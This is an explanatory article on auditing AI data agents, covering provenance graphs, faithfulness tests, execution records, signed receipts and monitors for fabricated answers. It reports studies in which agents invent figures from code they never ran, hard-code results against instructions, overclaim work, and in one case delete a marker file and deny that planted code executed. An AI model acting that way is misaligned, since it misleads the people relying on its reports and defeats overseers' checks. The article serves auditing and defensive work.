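The first six lines are ordinary Python that the agent doesn't have to annotate. After each piece of code runs, the runtime compares the current variables with the earlier ones and analyzes the code to find which variables went into each new one. It can therefore connect `average` to `revenue` and `n_customers`. The runtime keeps the input data and all the code in order, but it doesn't store these connections permanently. To inspect a variable, a person reruns the code up to that point. Jin and colleagues decided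 against a separate copy of the data layer because it would have to imitate everything Python libraries do, including changing a table in place.

The `bind` operation turns a value into a claim. The agent supplies a sentence with at least one placeholder and names the variable that fills it. The runtime inserts the value and saves a copy with the claim. The runtime rejects any sentence without a placeholder, so every claim is linked to a variable.

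The `infer` operation derives a new claim from existing ones. The agent has to list the premises, state the conclusion and give a reason. The runtime rejects premises that aren't claims, and it rejects an empty conclusion or reason. It doesn't check whether the conclusion follows from the premises.

With `submit_answer`, the agent marks the final claim and ends the run. The runtime then searches backwards through the premises and keeps only the answer's ancestors, meaning everything from which a path leads to the answer. An auditor can follow the same path down to the tables:

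```
answer
  ← north_claim, south_claim
  ← north, south
  ← average
  ← revenue, n_customers
  ← joined, paid
  ← customers, payments
```

For a short question, the user sees the text of the final claim as the answer. For a long report, a language model rewrites the final claims as prose. The model is prompted not to invent facts, but it still might, so a reviewer should compare the prose with the claims.

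The graph is coarser than database provenance because a data node is a whole variable. If the agent forgot the trial filter and wrote `paid = customers`, the graph would show the same path from `south` to the customers table, without identifying customer 4. To notice the mistake, the auditor would have to read the first line of code or list the rows as above. *AI-Assisted Authoring for Transparent, Data-Driven Documents* (2026) describes finer links, which connect a phrase in a text to the individual data elements behind it. These links rely on Fluid, a programming language that tracks provenance itself, whereas most data agents write SQL or Python.

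### Training a model to build the graph

Jin and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to use these operations. It first learned by imitation from runs that the larger Qwen3-32B had completed, both as single steps and as whole runs. Reinforcement learning on about 12,000 further tasks came next. The model attempted each task eight times, and each attempt earned a reward with three main parts:

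```
R = 0.40 · R_process + 0.15 · R_infer + 0.35 · R_outcome

R_process  share of the agent's code actions that ran without an error
R_infer    average verdict on the infer steps
R_outcome  judge's score for the final answer (0 to 3), divided by 3
```

The model was also penalized for never submitting an answer and for overlong responses. GPT-4o-mini judged every `infer` step from its premises, reason and conclusion, and gave +1 if the conclusion followed. The penalty for a bad inference is −0.5 in the paper's main text and −1 in its appendix. The judge had to ignore whether the final answer was right, so the model was penalized for an unsupported inference even when its answer was correct.

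Jin and colleagues give no reward for `bind`. They consider one unnecessary because the runtime accepts only variables that exist, so no part of the reward directly tests whether a sentence describes its variable correctly.

Rewarding only the final answer, and not good steps as well, lowered the overall score from 73.68 to 65.35, below the 70.42 that the model reached without any reinforcement learning. One reason was that longer runs received more training updates, so the model learned to be wordy.

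The full VeriGraph system scored 73.68 across four benchmarks, just above the 73.22 of Claude 4.5 Opus, the best general model in the comparison, which worked in an ordinary loop with a Python tool. Claude did better on three of the benchmarks, but VeriGraph scored 66.43 to Claude's 53.07 on DSBench, a set of tasks over several tables. Newer models have since replaced Claude 4.5 Opus, but the result is strong for an 8-billion-parameter model and suggests that building the graph needn't reduce accuracy.

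### What the grounding rate measures

To measure how well an answer could be checked, Jin and colleagues defined the grounding rate as the share of factual claims in an agent's answers that the agent's own evidence supports.

| Agent | Grounding rate |
|---|---|
| VeriGraph-8B | 87.61% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.52% |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.17% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 74.16% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 73.86% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 73.57% |
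| Qwen3-32B | 71.95% |
| DataMind | 71.64% |
| QwQ-32B | 69.89% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 64.08% |
| DeepAnalyze | 61.35% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.52% |

DataMind and DeepAnalyze are models trained for data analysis, and the other competitors are general or coding models with a Python tool. VeriGraph leads GPT-5.4 by 9.09 points and Claude 4.5 Opus by 14.04, though the paper gives the larger figure as its lead over the strongest of these models. It leads Qwen3-8B, the model it started from, by 28 points.

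For the measurement, a language model first splits the answer into single factual claims. For each claim, a program selects the pieces of evidence that share the most numbers and words with it. A judge model then decides whether those pieces are enough to support the claim.

However, the evidence for the ordinary agents was the entire transcript, with thoughts, code and outputs, while for VeriGraph it was the claim nodes behind the answer, which are short sentences the agent wrote. A judge can match an answer to such sentences more easily than to a table printed in a long transcript. When the answer is a single bound claim, there is no other claim node behind it, so the only possible evidence is the claim itself. Some of VeriGraph's lead probably comes from this format. The format still helps a reviewer, who has to read the same material, but the lead isn't evidence that VeriGraph's claims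 are more often true.

In one of the paper's experiments, a version of the model wrote well-supported claims that didn't answer the questions. This version had learned from single steps but not from whole runs. It had the highest grounding rate, 95.01%, but its score on TableBench, a set of questions about single tables, fell from 73.58 to 6.22.

### Errors that survive a complete path

If the agent omits the trial filter but keeps the sentences in the code above, `bind` will produce "South's revenue per customer, without trials, is 130". The description is false, even though the value is real, the variable exists and the result can be traced to both tables. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that `bind` doesn't prove a description true. The judge for the grounding rate would also accept this one, because it compares the answer with the claims and doesn't check the customers table.

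Their showcase report on card payments seems to contain an error of this kind. In one claim, which can be traced to the fee table, the fee rates range from 10% to 99%, with a mean of 54.3%. A card fee of half the payment would be extraordinary, so the column almost certainly uses another unit, perhaps hundredths of a percent.

The same report doubtfully infers that three channels have a high risk of disputed payments because three statistics "independently" identify them. But according to the claims, every disputed payment was made by credit card and had the same ACI code (a field in the payment record), so the statistics largely count the same disputes. At least the graph puts the premises next to the conclusion, where a reviewer can notice the overlap.

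Wrong descriptions of real numbers are common in current agents as well. Zhu, White and colleagues (2026), in *NumTrace*, gave Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 540 questions about US company filings and checked every number in their reports in three ways:

- The value check asks whether the digits match the cited source and whether the arithmetic is right.
- The binding check asks whether the number belongs to the entity, concept, period, unit and scope that the report gives it.
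- The support check asks whether the cited source is authoritative and backs both the number and its meaning.

Depending on the agent, 67.5% to 81.8% of the claims that failed at least one check passed the value check but failed the binding check. When asked how many shares of a games company an investment group held, GPT-6 Astra answered 256, which was the holding of one firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645. On questions about such groups, about 91% of claims passed the value check, but fewer than half passed the binding check.

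Some of these errors began with the search for documents. In a separate test, standard searches found all the necessary passages for only 57% of the questions. The category is also wider than mislabelling, because it includes correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs. Checking values and bindings separately is useful to an auditor. The claim "North's revenue per customer is 300" would pass a value check, because 300 is North's total, but fail a binding check. Zhu and colleagues tested bindings against reference answers they had prepared, and a company's reviewer can use the execution contract instead.

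A path can also end at numbers that the model typed. In another of VeriGraph's examples, the agent decides which of three warehouses to restock, and the printed code hard-codes the stock table. If the model had copied 120 as 210, every later step would have been consistent with the mistake. An auditor should check that the path ends at a file or a query result rather than a constant in the code.

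Provenance does not reveal rows missing from an export. If the export had stopped after P3, the path from `south` would still reach both tables. Row-level provenance would not reveal the gap either, because a payment that never arrived has no label to set to 0. Rows that a filter wrongly removed are easier to find, since the auditor can compare the contributing rows with the full table.

The backward search removes whatever the answer didn't use. Suppose the agent had first bound the claim that North led on total revenue and then switched to the average. The earlier claim isn't an ancestor of the answer, so the exported graph omits it. Wang and colleagues point out that different runs can have the same graph of supporting evidence, so nobody can reconstruct a run from that graph alone. In the warehouse example, Jin and colleagues describe the calculations for the two rejected warehouses as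 important audit evidence. The builder should therefore store the full graph and the code along with the pruned graph.

When an agent keeps only ordinary logs, *AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) uses them to rebuild a graph of how its calls depend on each other, including branches that led nowhere. It adds an edge when a later call refers to something an earlier call returned, such as a file name. It keeps weaker matches as candidates and marks edits suggested by a language model, so a reviewer can distinguish a recorded dependency from a guess. Wu and colleagues have labelled 234 dependencies in 10 traces by hand to test the method, but they have not yet published its accuracy.

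## Checking that the recorded code ran and produced the answer

Provenance can link a figure to its source rows only if a program computed the figure. Suppose the trace for the manager's question contains the correct query followed by the sentence "South had the highest revenue per customer, at 240." The database may have run the query and returned 240, or the model may have written the query as ordinary text and then worked out or guessed the number itself. Without running the query, a good model would often be right with five payments but could only guess with five million, and its text can look exactly the same as if the query had run.

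### Editing a query to see whether the answer follows

A model that answers without running its query might still base the answer on that query. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 12 models and four benchmarks. In each benchmark, the model writes an intermediate structure, such as a query or a checklist, then answers. A fixed rule computes the answer that the structure implies, so the researchers can change the structure and know what the new answer should be.

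| Benchmark | Input | Structure | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabFact | a table and a statement about it | a query that tests the statement | swap a column or an operator |
| CRUXEval | a short Python function and its input | the variables' values at each step | change a value |
| RiceChem | a student's chemistry answer | a grading checklist | flip an entry |
| AVeriTeC | a claim and evidence about it | yes-or-no answers to smaller questions | flip an answer |

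In one CRUXEval-style example from the paper, a function adds 1 to its input and doubles the result. For the input 3, the model correctly writes y = 4 and answers 8. The researchers then change the line to y = 7, leave the function as it is, and have the model answer again. A model that relies on its written steps should now answer 14, while one that recomputes from the function will still answer 8. If the model's original steps were wrong, the researchers correct them instead.

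An equivalent edit for the manager's question would be to delete the query's WHERE line, which should change the answer from South to North.

Somov and colleagues define two measures of faithfulness. For question i, mᵢ is the structure the model wrote and yᵢ is its answer. An asterisk marks the edited structure and the model's answer after the edit. C is the rule that computes an answer from a structure, and 1[…] equals 1 if the bracketed condition is true and 0 otherwise.

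```
F_ID     = (1/N) · Σ 1[ C(mᵢ) = yᵢ ]

F_Strong = (1/N) · Σ 1[ C(mᵢ) = yᵢ  and  C(mᵢ*) = yᵢ* ]
```

F_ID is the share of questions on which the model's answer agrees with its own structure. F_Strong also requires the answer to agree with the structure after the edit, so it can't be higher than F_ID. A large gap between them means the model's answers often matched its structures without depending on them.

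| Model | TabFact F_ID | TabFact F_Strong | CRUXEval F_ID | CRUXEval F_Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Qwen-3 235B | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.16 |
| Average of all 12 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.23 |

The gap on TabFact is small mainly because the models' answers rarely matched their own queries to begin with. On CRUXEval, the largest model was the most consistent before the edit and one of the least consistent after it. It was probably good enough at reading code to get the answer from the function without using its written steps.

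In a sense, that model was right to ignore the edit, because the function does return 8. But the result is still a warning to auditors that written steps that agree with an answer are weak evidence that the model used them to reach it.

The models also followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one. So a reviewer who fixes a query in the conversation and asks the model to update its answer may get the old answer back. Stronger instructions didn't reliably help. When the prompt told models to treat the structure as the "ultimate truth", Qwen-3 8B's F_Strong on TabFact stayed at 0.19 and Llama-3.1 8B's fell from 0.17 to 0.09.

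### Having software compute the answer

In another experiment, Somov and colleagues gave eight models a tool that applied the rule C. Each model passed its structure to the tool, and the tool's result counted as the answer. The gap between the two measures fell below 0.03 in most combinations of model and benchmark. The exceptions included two small models that had trouble writing a correct tool call on the chemistry benchmark, Gemma-2 2B (a gap of 0.26) and Falcon-3 3B (0.18). The size of the improvement is uncertain because the paper gives two different gaps, 0.41 and 0.63, for Qwen-3 8B on AVeriTeC without the tool.

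Much of this improvement follows from the design. The tool applies the rule perfectly, so the model can fail only by passing it something other than the structure. The model can no longer replace the result with its own answer. That is a good reason to have a database run every query, but in a data agent the model must also turn the result into a sentence, and the experiment didn't cover that step.

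The tool also doesn't make the structure correct. On TabFact, average accuracy was 0.49 when the models answered themselves and 0.28 when the tool ran their queries. On CRUXEval, it fell from 0.40 to 0.30. A model that writes a bad query can still get the answer right by looking at the table, but the tool can only run the query as written. Guessing would get about half of TabFact's true-or-false questions right, so many of the queries probably didn't run.

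All 12 models have open weights, and the researchers turned off Qwen 3's built-in reasoning. After an edit, the models had to write the answer without working it out first. Current models that reason at length may be much better at carrying out a query in text, but this matters little for a data agent, which can run the query in a database.

### Reports of runs that never happened

Running queries in a database helps only if the agent sends them there. In *VIDEE*, Lee, Ji and colleagues (2025) watched a coding agent, Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, analyze 2,000 news articles in ten sessions. In three of the six sessions that required a pipeline of several analyses, the agent wrote the code, never ran it, and reported findings anyway. In one status report, the agent invented counts of 156 mentions of Anthony Fauci and 132 of Kamala Harris. Lee and colleagues describe the reports as professional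 and easy to read, which made them more misleading.

In another session, the agent ran a demonstration script on only 50 articles and presented the output as the result for all 2,000. An auditor who checked only that some code had run would have missed this.

In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) attributed many invented results to the software around the model. Thirteen agents answered questions using simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. Gurram counted a trace as fabricated if the agent received no tool output but still reported a result that only a tool could have provided. This definition does not cover values invented after a tool returned faulty output.

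The share of traces with fabrication ranged from 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B, with Gemini-2.0-Flash at 38.5%. The true rates are probably higher, because the counting rule missed about a third of the cases that a judge model flagged.

In this setup, the model was supposed to write an action, wait for the result and then answer, but nothing forced it to stop after the action. If a response contained both an action and a final answer, the software accepted the answer and ended the run without carrying out the action. For the manager's question, a model could write the SQL query and "South, 240" in one response. The software would return that answer without sending the query to the database.

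Of the 469 traces in which a proprietary model made no tool call, 462 had an action and a final answer in the same response. The interface also affected how often models used tools. Qwen2.5-14B called a tool in 61% of traces with this interface and 93.5% with native function calling, where the model returns each call as structured data.

Gurram suggests using native function calling, making the model stop after each action, and rejecting any answer that follows an action the software hasn't executed. A builder can add the last check without changing the model. Gurram expects these changes to remove much of the fabrication, but the study didn't measure fabrication rates with them in place.

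A score based only on the final answer can miss that a model never ran its tools. A simple scoring method that looked for words from a reference text gave Gemini-2.0-Flash 63.4%. Gurram's validator, which also checked the tool calls and the values they returned, gave it 5.6% on the same traces. The model had run no tool in 94% of them, but its answers mentioned the right city or event.

These models are old, and current agents seem to invent whole runs less often. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) compared the final messages of 14 agent configurations with their command logs, across 18 runs of each. It counted runs in which the agent claimed that tests had passed when it had run none, hid a destructive command, or edited files and reported almost nothing. Most configurations had no such runs, but Claude Code had two and Gemini CLI had five.

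Agents still report more work than they have done. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of those runs were misleading, because the agent either claimed to have reviewed everything or didn't disclose the gap.

*AgentSWE* (2026) found another mismatch, between the code an agent ran and the code it delivered. In six reports, agents that had built software made claims that the records contradicted. In four of the six, the agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program worked, but the delivered file differed from every version it had executed. A data agent could make the same mistake by running a query, editing it, and saving only the edited version next to the old result.

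### Hard-coded results

Code can also run without doing the calculation. *PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 physics papers and asked them to program each paper's method, run it, and save the results as CSV files. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 34%, and no agent fully reproduced any paper.

In several tasks, the agent wrote plausible simulation code, ran into errors or slow calculations, and then filled the output files with typed-in values, simplified formulas or curves fitted by hand. The instructions prohibited hard-coded outputs. In a simulation of quantum particles on a lattice, the scripts that produced the figures used exponential curves with fixed decay constants instead of the simulation. Some of the results were wrong by orders of magnitude, but the files had the right format.

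Qiu and colleagues suspect that agents gradually lose track of such prohibitions during long runs. They didn't test this explanation, and they don't report how many runs contained invented data.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight combinations of model and agent software on 100 research tasks each. A judging agent inspected the code, logs and reports, and found invented results in 3 of 100 runs with Claude Opus 4.8, 3 with Claude Sonnet 5, and 36 with Qwen3.7-Max. However, 60.5% of all 800 runs contained a claim unsupported by anything the agent had run, and such claims were about as common with the strongest models as with the others. These counts are approximate because the judging agent agreed fairly well, but not perfectly, with human experts on a sample of 50 runs (a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement).

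One of those runs shows why reading the code isn't always enough. The task was to search for the best design for correcting errors in a quantum computer. The agent's program contained a real search, but the search was turned off by default, and the program returned a stored answer unless someone changed that setting. Fei and colleagues think the answer probably came from an earlier run of the search, but the delivered program didn't compute it. An auditor could establish that only by finding out which branch of the code had run.

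A data agent could return hard-coded results with a query like this:

```sql
SELECT 'South' AS region, 240 AS revenue_per_customer
UNION ALL
SELECT 'North', 150;
```

The database runs the query without an error and returns the same two rows as the correct query. The execution record is genuine and the final answer matches it, but the query that ran never reads the payments.

### Three checks on the execution record

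An auditor can catch most of these failures by protecting the execution record, matching the answer to it, and searching the code for constants.

The agent must not be able to write or edit the execution record. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) describes tests with a planted file that Python could load in place of the library the agent wanted. In one trial, GLM-5.3 reported that the file had never run, although an independent log recorded 19 executions. The planted code left a marker file when it ran. GPT-5.6 Luna deleted the marker in one trial and overwrote it in another, but logs outside the agent's workspace preserved the evidence.

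The software that sends a data agent's queries to the database should write the record where the agent has no write access. The database's own query log can serve as a second copy. If the record contains no executions, the system should reject any answer that reports a figure from the data. To catch edits made after the last run, the software can store a hash of every program it executes and compare the saved program's hash with those.

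The record also needs the query as the database received it, because this can differ from what the model wrote, and an auditor who read only the model's text would not see the difference. Gurram tested the effect of such differences by changing one argument of an agent's first tool call after the model had written it, for example from London to Manchester. Among the pairs of runs where every changed call executed without an error, the share of wrong answers rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. It was rare for an agent to notice the change and repeat the call with the right value. In an ordinary system, a software layer that adds a row limit to each query could have a similar effect.

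The next check matches every value in the answer to an output in the record. For the manager's answer, the software should find "South" and 240 in the same row of the final query's result. Searching for 240 anywhere in the trace is too lenient, because 240 is also the amount of payment P4, and the agent may have printed the payments table earlier.

Exact matching can also be too strict. If the agent writes that South's figure is 60% higher than North's, the claim follows from 240 and 150, but no output contains 60. The software can allow rounding and simple calculations, or the builder can require the agent to compute every reported number in a recorded program. The second option requires an extra query but makes coincidental matches less likely. VeriGraph's `bind` operation inserts the value into the sentence, so no matching is needed.

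Gurram tested a simple matching rule, which withheld an answer if it contained a number that appeared in no tool output. With GPT-4o-mini, the rule withheld 62 answers, and only 24% of them were wrong, compared with 56% of the model's answers overall. One reason was that the rule treated list numbering and parts of dates as reported figures. The percentages are rough because they come from the same word-matching score that overrated Gemini-2.0-Flash. But a builder should distinguish types of values, such as dates, prices and identifiers, before comparing them. Gurram's more detailed validator does this, and also accepts averages, ranges and unit conversions.

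The last check is to search the code for constants that should have been computed. A rule flags any number or name in the program that also appears in the answer, unless it comes from the question or the execution contract. The hard-coded query above contains 'South' and 240, so the rule would flag both. The software can also reject a query that reads none of the tables in the contract. Many constants are legitimate, such as the 'trial' in the filter or a factor that converts cents to dollars, so a person should review what the search finds.

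Some substitutions contain no suspicious number. In one run that Fei and colleagues describe, the agent was supposed to learn the solution of an equation from training data. It instead found the exact solution in the task's documentation and submitted the formula sin(πx) without reading the data, and its error was almost zero.

Changing the input can expose this kind of shortcut, much as editing the structure did in the faithfulness experiment. The auditor could copy the snapshot, change P4 from 240 to 340 in the copy, and rerun the program. The correct query would then return 340 for South, but the hard-coded one would still return 240. On the unchanged snapshot, both would return 240.

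The auditor has to choose the change carefully. Suppose the agent replaced the trial filter with `WHERE c.customer_id IN (1, 2, 3)`. This query reads both tables and returns the correct result for the new amount. To expose the fixed list, the auditor would have to add another customer with a paid account to the copy.

### Signed logs and cryptographic proofs

These checks assume that nobody has altered the execution record. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes NabaOS, which signs a receipt for every tool call. Each receipt includes an identifier, the tool's name, the time, and digests of the input and output. The signature is an HMAC, a short code computed from the receipt's contents and a secret key. The model has no access to the key, so it can't produce a valid receipt for a call that didn't happen.

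Checking an answer against its receipts took less than 15 milliseconds. Basu inserted errors into 1,200 test answers, and the system caught 94.2% of the invented tool calls and 87.6% of the wrong counts. It also raised false alarms on 4% of 600 correct answers. Since the errors were artificial, the rates for a real agent could be quite different.

A valid receipt shows that the key holder recorded a particular output for a particular call, but not that the tool's data was right or that the call suited the question. Basu lists the number of results among the protected fields, but the printed formula for the signature omits it. An auditor who has the original output can check its digest and recount the results, but a builder would do better to sign the count too. Numbering the receipts makes deletions easier to notice.

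HMAC uses the same key to create and check a signature, so anyone who can check a receipt can also forge one. If outsiders need to verify the log, the company should use public-key signatures, which outsiders can check but not create. The company could still sign a false record.

A cryptographic proof of the query's execution removes the need to trust the company on this point. *PoneglyphDB* (Gu, Fang and Nawab, 2024) describes a database system that produces such proofs without revealing the data. The owner first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the database's contents without disclosing them. For each query, the system builds equations that hold only if every filter, join and sum is correct, then proves that they hold for the committed data. An outsider could use the proof to verify that the manager's query returns 240 for South without seeing any payments.

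The proofs take much longer to produce than to check. For three standard benchmark queries on a database whose largest table had 60,000 rows, producing a proof took between 161 and 313 seconds on a server with 192 GB of memory, and checking it took less than a second. If an auditor is allowed to see the data, running the query again on the snapshot is much simpler.

The proof also depends on which data the owner committed to. If the export had stopped after P3 and the owner had committed to the incomplete table, the system could produce a valid proof that South's revenue per customer was 0. Gu and colleagues therefore suggest that an auditor both sides trust read the raw database and confirm that the commitment matches it.

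## Checking that the agent received complete and trustworthy data

A program can run exactly as recorded and still name the wrong region because some of the data never reached it. Suppose the agent fetches the payments through a tool that returns at most three rows, then does the rest of the calculation in Python. The tool returns these rows:

| payment_id | customer_id | amount |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | 1 | 100 |
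| P2 | 1 | 100 |
| P3 | 2 | 100 |

The agent leaves out the trial customer, adds up each region's payments and divides by the region's number of customers. This gives 300 / 2 = 150 for North and 0 / 1 = 0 for South, so the agent answers that North had the highest revenue per customer. Every step is correct for these three rows, but the right answer is South, with 240.

An auditor who checks only whether the code ran will find nothing wrong, because it ran and its output contains 150. The trace can also have all seven properties that Dutta and Moharir require. The only clue is South's zero, and if the agent had used an inner join, South would be missing from the output.

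### How agents react to partial data

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford tested what agents do when a tool fails or returns damaged data. The agents worked with real files, SQLite databases, a local web server and a restricted command line. Each of the 30 tasks had a known answer and a second way to reach it. The researchers introduced nine types of fault, including time-outs, denied permissions and results with missing rows. Four agents, based on Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, completed 2,100 runs with these faults.

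A judge model compared each final answer with the known one. It counted a run as an honest failure if the agent reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result, and as a fabrication if the agent stated a wrong or unsupported result as fact. This definition of fabrication includes correct arithmetic on incomplete data, so the agent in the example would count as fabricating even though it made nothing up. In one of the study's runs, a tool returned half of the rows, and the agent gave the total revenue "across all rows" as 32,000 when the real total was 48,750.

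| Fault | Fabrication | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |
| All nine types | 17.3% | 37.1% | 45.6% |

The 38.3% figure is probably too low for data that really was incomplete. The partial-data fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred, for example because the result had only one row.

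DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 5.5% of all its runs, compared with 19% to 26% for the other agents, but it still fabricated in 27.2% of its runs with partial data. Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault matters more than the model. However, the type of fault explains only about 6% of the variation in fabrication, compared with 4% for the model, so neither is a good predictor for a single run. The best current models are stronger than these four and may well do better.

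Kaynar and colleagues call the underlying mistake silent ingestion, meaning that the agent accepts incomplete or corrupted output as valid and builds an answer on it. When a call kept failing with a visible error, agents that retried it three or more times fabricated answers in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that retried at most once. This is evidence against another explanation the researchers considered, that agents make up answers after many failed attempts. When the data was partial or malformed, agents retried at most once in 554 of 609 runs, and 27.8% of those 554 runs ended in fabrication. Too few agents retried more than once to show whether more retries would have helped.

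Another experiment, on 27 of the tasks, made the same tool call go wrong at the same point and varied only what the tool returned: a misleading partial result, a valid but empty result, or a message that the data was unavailable. The agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs with the partial result, 19.8% with the empty one and 16.0% with the message. DeepSeek-V4's rate was 25% with the partial result and zero with the message, while Llama 3.1 8B's rates were 37% and 33%. A tool that can't return a full result should therefore usually return an error instead of part of a table.

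The agents normally reasoned in text before each action. When the researchers removed this chain of thought, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% overall and from 38% to 52% with partial data, while the share of correct answers hardly changed. Writing out the reasoning probably gives an agent a chance to notice that a result looks incomplete.

Telling agents to report unavailable data and never invent a value lowered fabrication to 13.7% overall. This helped most when the tool returned an explicit error. When permission was denied, for example, fabrication fell from 15% to 6%, but with partial data it went from 38% to 40%. An agent that hasn't noticed missing rows can't report them, and the agent that answered "North, 150" would have been following the instruction.

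### A monitor with four checks

Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor, based on the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6. Once a run had produced an error, the monitor reviewed each further step and could send the agent advice. It also put the final answer through four checks, three of which were ordinary code:

| Check | What it does | Result for "North, 150" |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding (code) | Rejects the answer if none of its main values appears in any tool output | Passes, because the Python output contains 150 |
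| Surface (code) | Asks the agent to restate an answer that contains no checkable value | Not needed |
| Recompute (code) | Recalculates a sum, average or count from the retrieved rows and rejects a mismatch | Passes, because 300 / 2 is 150 |
| Drift (model) | Rejects an answer to a different question | Passes |

The monitor recalculated the answer before rejecting it for lack of grounding, because a correct total may not appear in any tool output. After a rejection, the agent could revise its answer once. An earlier version of the monitor only asked a model whether the answer was fabricated, and it rejected correct answers almost as often as wrong ones.

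With the full monitor, fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%, and the share of correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. But with partial data, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%, and the code checks alone didn't reduce it (the rate was 40.7%). One reason is that the monitor began supervising only after an error, and a truncated result doesn't produce one. The monitor never intervened in 224 of the 324 partial-data runs.

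The other reason is that a grounding check compares the answer with the data the agent received. The figure of 150 agrees with P1, P2 and P3, and P4 is not in the material the check reads. Requiring every number in the answer to match wouldn't help either.

A second model that reads the same output can also mistake a capped list for a complete one. In *Who Verifies the Tools?*, Jeffries gave three verifier models false answers based on the archive assistant's tool outputs, including answers that treated a capped list as complete. With the original outputs, such as "Found 20 document(s)", the verifiers accepted the capped-list answers in all 30 cases. When the outputs included the true number of matches, they accepted none.

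The question put to the verifier also matters. In another test, of 46 false answers written by agents, verifiers accepted 96% when asked whether the tool output supported the answer and 98% when asked whether the answer was correct. When the verifiers were also given the missing facts, they still accepted 61% when asked about support, but none when asked about correctness. A judge model therefore needs evidence that the agent didn't have, and a question that lets it use that evidence.

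The same limit applies when an agent checks its own work. In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) changed the results that tools returned to data agents but left the source tables intact. For example, a tool matched the highest revenue to the wrong store. Across three agent frameworks, success rates on 118 tasks fell from 92–99% to 59–67%.

When the tool corrupted only one result, running the task a second time and keeping the second answer raised Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate from 89% to 100%. The success rate was only 90% when the second run received the first answer and was told to verify it. In a more controlled test, agents recovered in 95 of 96 second attempts when they received clean evidence, and in none of 96 when the evidence was still corrupted. Calling the capped payments tool again returns the same three rows, so neither rerunning the task nor verifying the first answer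 would help the manager.

### Where rows get lost

Rows can be lost before they reach the database, inside the tool, or between the tool and the model. Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026), in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, measured losses between the tool and the model in an agent that diagnoses faults in Linux systems. The software around the model cut 3,827 of 11,189 results because they exceeded a fixed length. The largest prompt took up less than 6% of the text the model could accept, so there was plenty of room for the rest.

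When the software cut a result, it kept the beginning, so data near the end was more likely to be lost. In the cut results, one field reached the model in 99.3% of calls and another in only 4.7%. If a payments table is sorted by region, the same kind of cut could remove every row for the South region.

These cuts don't always lead to a wrong answer. In a controlled experiment, the agent found the faulty process in all 15 runs with cuts and in 14 of 15 without them. It could still find the process because other outputs also pointed to it, but it needed a median of 68 tool calls instead of 53. Sehgal and colleagues also inspected seven agent frameworks and found two that cut tool output by position. An auditor can notice such cuts only if the execution record includes the size of the full result.

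Tools often return less data than they could. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of tools that connect agents to scientific databases, found 38 cases of missing data or fields and only 8 of an entirely missing function.

Aggregating in the database is one way to avoid a row cap. The manager's SQL query returns only two rows, so a cap of three wouldn't affect it. The cap affected the agent's result because the agent fetched individual payments and added them up elsewhere. But if the database itself holds only three payments, the SQL query will also put North first.

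### Flags, counts, totals and dates

A truncation flag is a field in a tool's response that indicates whether the tool cut the result. On Databricks' data platform, the `row_limit` setting marks a trimmed result as truncated, but a LIMIT clause inside the query does not, according to the manual page *Execute a SQL statement*. Builders who want to cap results there should therefore use `row_limit`. If a tool has no flag, its developer can have it request one row more than the limit and report truncation if the extra row arrives.

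Software must read the truncation flag, because the rest of the response may look normal. In *DBSQL MCP output limit*, a post on a Databricks forum, Manas2000 shared the response to a query whose result exceeded the tool's limit. The status was "SUCCEEDED", and only the flag showed that the result had been cut. The response contained 32,768 rows, and `total_row_count` was also 32,768 because it counted only the delivered rows, so comparing the two numbers would have suggested that nothing was missing.

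A useful row count therefore has to come from a separate query, such as:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) AS row_count,
       COUNT(DISTINCT payment_id) AS payment_count,
       SUM(amount) AS total_amount
FROM payments;
```

The query returns 5, 5 and 560 for the full table, while the three rows that reached the agent give 3, 3 and 300. The cap can't affect the query's result because it is a single row.

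The sum serves as a control total, a figure computed separately to check that a set of records is complete. It can expose errors that a row count misses. If a faulty transfer loses P4 and duplicates P1, there are still five rows, but they add up to only 420. Counting the distinct payment numbers would also expose this error. Neither check would detect that two payments of different amounts had swapped customers, because neither figure would change. Control totals for each region would detect any swap that changes the manager's answer.

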